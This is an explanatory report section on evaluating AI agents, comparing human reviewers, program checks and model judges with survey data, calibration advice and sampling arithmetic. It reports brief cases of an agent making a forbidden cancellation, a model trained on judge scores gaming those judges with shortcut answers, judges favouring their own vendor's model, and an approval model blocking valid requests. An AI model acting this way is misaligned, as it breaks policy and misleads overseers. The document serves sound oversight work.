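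## How do teams divide the judging among people, tests and model judges?

People miss many errors and can read only a small share of an agent's work, so most teams combine them with automatic graders. The fullest account of how they do this comes from Pan and colleagues. Besides interviewing 20 teams, they collected 306 survey responses, 86 of which concerned agents already in use or in a pilot. Every survey question was optional, so the figures come from groups of different sizes:

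| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| People check the agent's results | 74% | 31 survey respondents |
| A model judge checks them | 52% | The same 31 |
| Rules in program code check them | 42% | The same 31 |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey respondents |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |

The 74% represents 23 of 31 people. Even if the sample had been random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. It wasn't random, because the researchers recruited through conferences, online courses and their own professional networks. They advise readers to treat the figures as evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each method is.

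In the survey, 39% of respondents used both people and a model judge, about three quarters of those who used a model judge. Every interviewed team with a model judge also had people review the judge's output.

The 15 teams without a benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers) relied on user feedback, on monitoring the live agent, or on giving two versions to different users and comparing the results. Some had few other options. A coding agent's tests run in minutes, but a team whose agent prepares insurance paperwork may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed.

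Later surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether human checking has become more or less common. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* drew 1,340 responses in late November and early December 2025. Among organizations that evaluated their agents, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used model judges. Nearly 23% of organizations with agents in production didn't evaluate them. LangChain sells software for testing agents, so its respondents may be more interested in testing than most.

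Many companies have not planned how to divide the judging. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating them, while 19 left testing to developers as a side task. Companies may also be growing more cautious about removing people from the judging. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on a survey of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents let agents make some changes to live systems on automatic evaluation alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the share was 56%. Few companies change such plans within a month, so part of the drop may come from a different mix of respondents.

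### Cost, coverage and typical errors

| | Program | Model judge | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Time to write the check, then almost nothing per run | Often cents or less per run, plus the work of calibration | Minutes or hours of paid time per run |
| Coverage | Every run, but only the conditions somebody wrote down | Every run, including tone and explanation | A small share of runs, but the reviewer can ask what the user wanted |
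| Typical error | Rejects good work in an unexpected form, or passes a fault it does not check for | Passes plausible work that is wrong | Overlooks errors, or applies a different standard from the next reviewer |

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared people, a test and a model judge on the same agent runs. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, attempted 90 airline and retail tasks from the successor to *τ-bench* in a total of 2,160 runs. The benchmark's program compared the final database from each run with an answer key. A model judge, also GPT-4.1 mini, read each transcript twice without the key. Two people labelled 120 of the runs without seeing the key or any other grader's verdict.

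A version of the model judge with the company's policy in its prompt cost $5.10 for all 2,160 runs, or about a quarter of a cent each. A person spending ten minutes on each transcript would have needed 360 hours.

It was also steady, giving the same verdict both times on 98.2% of the runs. But it agreed with the benchmark's program on only 56.2%, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the program failed. The human labels suggest that the judge was usually the one in the wrong. Im also tested a very simple rule, which asks only whether the answer key expects a change to the database and whether one occurred. The table shows how each grader compared with people on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, as estimated shares of all runs:

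| Grader | Agreed with people | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's program | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Simple rule | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% |
| Model judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% |

In one run, an airline agent cancelled a booking at a customer's request, although the policy did not allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the judge passed the run. The labelled sample contained 11 forbidden changes like this, and the judge passed all of them, with or without the policy in its prompt. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six without the policy. With the policy, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 runs in which people had found nothing wrong.

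The simple rule also caught all 11, but this was nearly guaranteed, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if the database had changed when no change was expected, which is what the rule checks. A fairer test is the 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. The rule caught 24 of these, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's program caught 40. In most of the runs the rule missed, the agent made the expected kind of change but with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

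Im recommends the rule for live services, where a company would state in advance whether each type of request should change the database. This works for requests that should never change anything, such as a question about opening hours. It helps less with cancellations, because the policy allows some and forbids others, and telling them apart is the hard part of the agent's job.

The human labels are imperfect as well. Im and a colleague did the labelling. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the task correctly, but only 0.31 on whether it had followed the policy, even after they met to agree on the criteria. On the policy question, none of the automatic graders in the main comparison did better than a rule that marks every run compliant.

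A judge that only reads a transcript can't look up missing facts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys a newer kind of judge that carries out its own checks before giving a verdict. In the airline example, such a judge might look up the fare and the time of booking. Teams would still have to test whether the extra information helps, since adding the policy document made Im's strongest judge less accurate overall.

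### Calibrating a model judge

To calibrate a model judge, a team measures its errors against people's verdicts and revises the judge until the errors are acceptable. Jarmak describes the usual order of work, which starts with experts writing the criteria and independently labelling the same sample of cases. Where they disagree, they clarify the criteria and label new cases, because a judge cannot reliably reproduce a standard that the experts apply differently. The team then runs the judge on labelled cases, studies where it disagrees with the experts and revises the judge's instructions.

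The last comparison has to use fresh cases, and reworded versions of earlier cases don't count. If the team revises the instructions until the judge gets 100 particular transcripts right, the judge may still be no better than before on others.

The sample also needs enough failures. In one of Jarmak's examples, 2% of cases are clearly defective. A random sample of 100 would contain about two defects, so missing one would change the judge's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests including more of the rare cases and reporting errors separately for good and bad work. In another of Jarmak's examples, the labelled set has 40 defective cases and 80 sound ones. The judge flags 32 of the defective cases (80%) and 12 of the sound ones (15%).

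Suppose the shop uses that judge on 1,000 refunds, of which 20 are wrong:

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct refund | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| Total | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |

The judge is right about 849 of the 1,000 refunds. A judge that passed everything would be right about 98% of them and catch no errors, so overall accuracy is a poor way to choose between judges. Only about one flagged refund in ten is wrong, so most of the flagged refunds that staff have to review are correct.

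Calibrating a model judge against human labels can greatly improve it. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes judges for Sidekick, an assistant for people who run online shops. At least three product experts labelled real conversations, and the developers revised the judges' prompts. Agreement between judge and experts, measured by kappa, rose from 0.02, hardly better than chance, to 0.61, compared with 0.69 among the experts themselves. Shopify does not say whether it measured the 0.61 on conversations the developers had not used to revise the prompts.

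The judges became less reliable when Shopify used their scores to train a model, because the model found answers that scored well without being right. When asked for customers with enabled accounts, it searched for customers with the tag "enabled" instead of checking the account status. The developers had to revise the judges again to catch such answers. A judge that agrees with experts on ordinary work may therefore still misjudge work from a model trained using that judge's scores.

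A model judge also does better with a narrow question and a reference answer. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) had GPT-4.1 check each part of a task separately against written notes on what the agent should have achieved. The judge ran several times, and the majority verdict counted. Its kappa with a human rater was between 0.84 and 0.92. In Im's study, the same model had only the transcript and passed nine of the 11 forbidden changes. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a team may gain more from writing good notes than from buying a slightly better model.

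Anthropic recommends using a separate model judge for each quality and telling each judge to answer "Unknown" when the evidence is insufficient. A team has to recalibrate its judges after changing the criteria, the type of work or the model behind a judge. Otherwise, a change in scores could come from the judge rather than the agent.

### Inconsistent and partial judges

Im's judge rarely changed its verdict, but it only had to choose between pass and fail. Judges that award points can vary much more, as *The Verification Horizon* found when it had one re-score the same sessions. Running a judge several times and taking the majority or the average reduces this variation, but it doesn't correct a bias that appears every time.

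Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) measured one such preference in *AgentLens*, a set of coding-agent tests from Explyt, which makes its own coding agent. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 do the same tasks, then had each model judge which had done better on qualities such as tool use, following instructions and pleasantness. The judges disagreed on the winner in 36 of 157 comparisons. In 29 of those, each judge preferred the agent built on its own company's model, and in the other seven, each preferred its rival's.

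Pleasantness, the most subjective quality, accounted for 11 of the 29 and none of the seven. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average, so the bias changed close decisions but not the overall winner. The test covers only two models, but a team choosing between similar agents has reason to use a judge from a third company, or one judge from each agent's company.

Presentation order mattered less, and the results hardly changed when Podivilov and colleagues swapped which agent's work came first. Early model judges were much more sensitive to order. ICLR Blogposts cites a test in which Claude-v1, a model from 2023, showed a position bias of 75%.

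### Sending doubtful cases to experts

A team with a calibrated judge still has to decide which runs a person should see. The two teams mentioned earlier send experts the judge's low-confidence cases and a random share of the rest. One team's agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, and the other's works on faults in live computer systems.

The random share is necessary because the judge can be wrong even when its confidence is high. If the shop's staff review only the 163 refunds that the judge flagged, they will find 147 false alarms and never see the four wrong refunds that it passed. They might well decide that the judge is too strict and loosen it, which would let more wrong refunds through.

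Suppose they also read a random 5% of the refunds that passed, or about 42 a day. If they recognize every error they see, they have a 19% chance of finding at least one of the four errors on a given day, and an 87% chance over ten days. The sample also lets them estimate how often the judge misses errors, which they could not do from complaints or from refunds that happened to look odd.

Im's results show that sending only doubtful cases to experts, without also sending a random share, can miss most of a judge's mistakes. A team might treat a case as doubtful when two readings by the same judge disagree. In Im's study, this rule would have sent only about 2% of the runs to experts. The judge had wrongly passed about 40% of the runs, and it made nearly all of its mistakes in both readings.

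The number of cases that go to experts also has to fit the time they have. At five minutes each, 163 flagged refunds take almost 14 hours, or nearly a full working day for two people. If the shop has only one reviewer, it can raise the threshold for flagging and accept more missed errors, or improve the judge. Asking the reviewer to work twice as fast would probably also increase the number of missed errors, but the increase wouldn't appear in the figures.

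### Using repeated runs to choose what to read

Before release, a team can run each task several times and send reviewers to the tasks with mixed results. AgentLens pairs each of its 16 coding scenarios with a neutral and a mildly rude simulated user, giving 32 test points. Podivilov and colleagues ran an agent based on the model GLM-5.1 five times on each point. According to the automatic checks, the agent passed 15 points every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

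The agent's overall score did not show this, because successes on some points offset failures on others. The score averaged 67.3 out of 100 over the five rounds, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. A team that looked only at the total would have thought the agent very stable.

The five rounds produced 160 transcripts. A reviewer who takes one success and one failure from each of the 16 mixed points reads only 32. The pairs are also easier to learn from than single failures. Both runs in a pair began with the same request, so the reviewer can look for the step where they diverged, as Bjarnason and colleagues did with the two Django runs.

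This method can't find an error that the agent makes in every run. The affected point will appear among the 15 that always passed if the checks don't cover the error, or as a constant failure if they do. A constant failure may also mean that the test is broken. Five runs are also too few to prove that a point is stable, because an agent with a 90% chance of success will pass all five 59% of the time. Reviewers should therefore read the constant failure and a few random transcripts from the points that always passed, as well as the mixed ones.

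Reading also helps a team decide what to fix. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop products with language models. Many had collected evaluation results but couldn't use them to improve their products, because they couldn't tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model had caused a failure.

A model judge can do some of this reading if it explains its scores. For example, Kimi K2.6 came last on the AgentLens leaderboard with 28.1 points, and the judge mentioned incorrectly formatted tool calls in 20 of its 21 written reviews of the model's tool use. The researchers traced these errors to the outside service through which they were using the model. Someone who saw only the score might have rejected the model for a fault in the service.

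### How much do people have to read?

If a failure occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of finding at least one example among n randomly chosen transcripts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, a developer who reads ten transcripts has an 18% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰) of seeing it at least once. A developer who finds nothing wrong in those ten has therefore learned very little about whether the agent fails this way. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the developer would need to read 149 transcripts.

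The formula assumes that the reviewer recognizes the failure when it appears. If reviewers notice only a share d of failures, p × d replaces p. At d = 50%, close to the rate at which participants caught wrong answers in the third browser study, the number to read rises from 149 to 299. At ten minutes each, reading them takes about 50 hours.

| Failure occurs in | Transcripts needed if reviewers notice every failure | If they notice half |
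|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 29 | 59 |
| 2% of runs | 149 | 299 |
| 0.1% of runs | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.01% of runs | 29,956 | 59,914 |

When a failure occurs in 2% of runs or fewer, the number of runs that must be read is about 3 / (p × d), so a failure one tenth as common requires reading about ten times as many runs.

The same calculation shows what a team can conclude when reviewers find no failures. If reviewers who notice every failure read 149 transcripts and find none, the failure rate is probably below 2%. If they notice only half of failures, it is probably below 4%. To know which limit applies, a team needs an estimate of its reviewers' detection rate, which it can get by planting known errors, as suggested for the refund screen.

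Reviewers can read far fewer transcripts if they know where faults are likely. Suppose 2% of all refunds are wrong, but every wrong one involves a gift card, and gift cards make up 5% of refunds. Then 40% of gift-card refunds are wrong, and reading six randomly chosen gift-card transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong refund. A team can use complaints, past faults and mixed results to choose such groups. It still needs a random sample of everything else, because new faults may occur outside those groups.

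The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If a faulty update causes 20 wrong refunds one afternoon, a sample taken that morning will miss them all. Reading a few transcripts every day is more likely to catch such a cluster than reading the same total once a month.

### Failures too rare to find by reading

Suppose the refund agent sends a very large payment to the wrong person in one run out of 10,000. At 1,000 refunds a day, reviewers would have to read every transcript for about a month to have a 95% chance of finding one. By then the agent would probably have made about three such payments. If reviewers missed half of the failures in the transcripts they read, they would have to read about 60,000 transcripts, which is roughly five years of full-time work for one person.

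Model judges and programs can check every run, so they may catch failures in runs that people would never review. But a program catches only the failures it was written to detect, and a model judge may pass a failure, as Im's did. Any check on finished work also comes too late if nobody can reverse the result. For failures that are rare and severe, a team has to limit what the agent can do.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed limit what their agents can do in several ways. One agent can read a company's live systems and write reports about faults, but cannot change anything. Others work in a separate copy of the system, where programs check their changes before these reach the live system. Another agent has only the access rights of the employee using it. Agents that deal with outside customers often follow a fixed order of steps and need a person's approval at critical points.

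Such limits remain common. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a survey of 1,100 people by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Use of agents has risen sharply, but most respondents' organizations still restrict agents' autonomy. *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments* (Lorica, 2026) gives two examples. At the power company Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers check the output and make the decisions. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 agents working in sequence help staff write credit memos, and the staff remain responsible for the final analysis. Lorica cautions that most published accounts like these come from the companies themselves or their suppliers.

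For refunds, the payment software can enforce the limits on amount and card described earlier and refuse a second refund on the same order. These limits don't weaken over a long day as a supervisor's attention does. They also cap the loss from any mistake by the agent, including one nobody foresaw, at the price of the order. The supervisor can approve the few cases that need an exception, such as a customer whose original card has expired. If the supervisor catches half of the wrong refunds among these, approval halves the losses from them, so it works best where the limits already keep the possible loss small.

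A team can also have a model approve actions, but it has to test that model like any other grader. Im had a model check each database change before the agent made it. If the model objected, the agent could revise the change twice, and the strictest version stopped the run if the model still objected. Without these checks, the agents made a forbidden change in 11.1% of runs, and the checks did not significantly reduce that share.

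In two retail runs that Im examined closely, the checking model blocked or discouraged valid requests because it received only part of the conversation. The software passed on only the first 800 characters of each message. In one run, the order's status began at about character 950, so the model kept rejecting a legitimate change because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending. A test with only forbidden requests would not have revealed this fault, since a check that rejects everything would pass. The shop should therefore test its own approval step on valid refunds as well as invalid ones.
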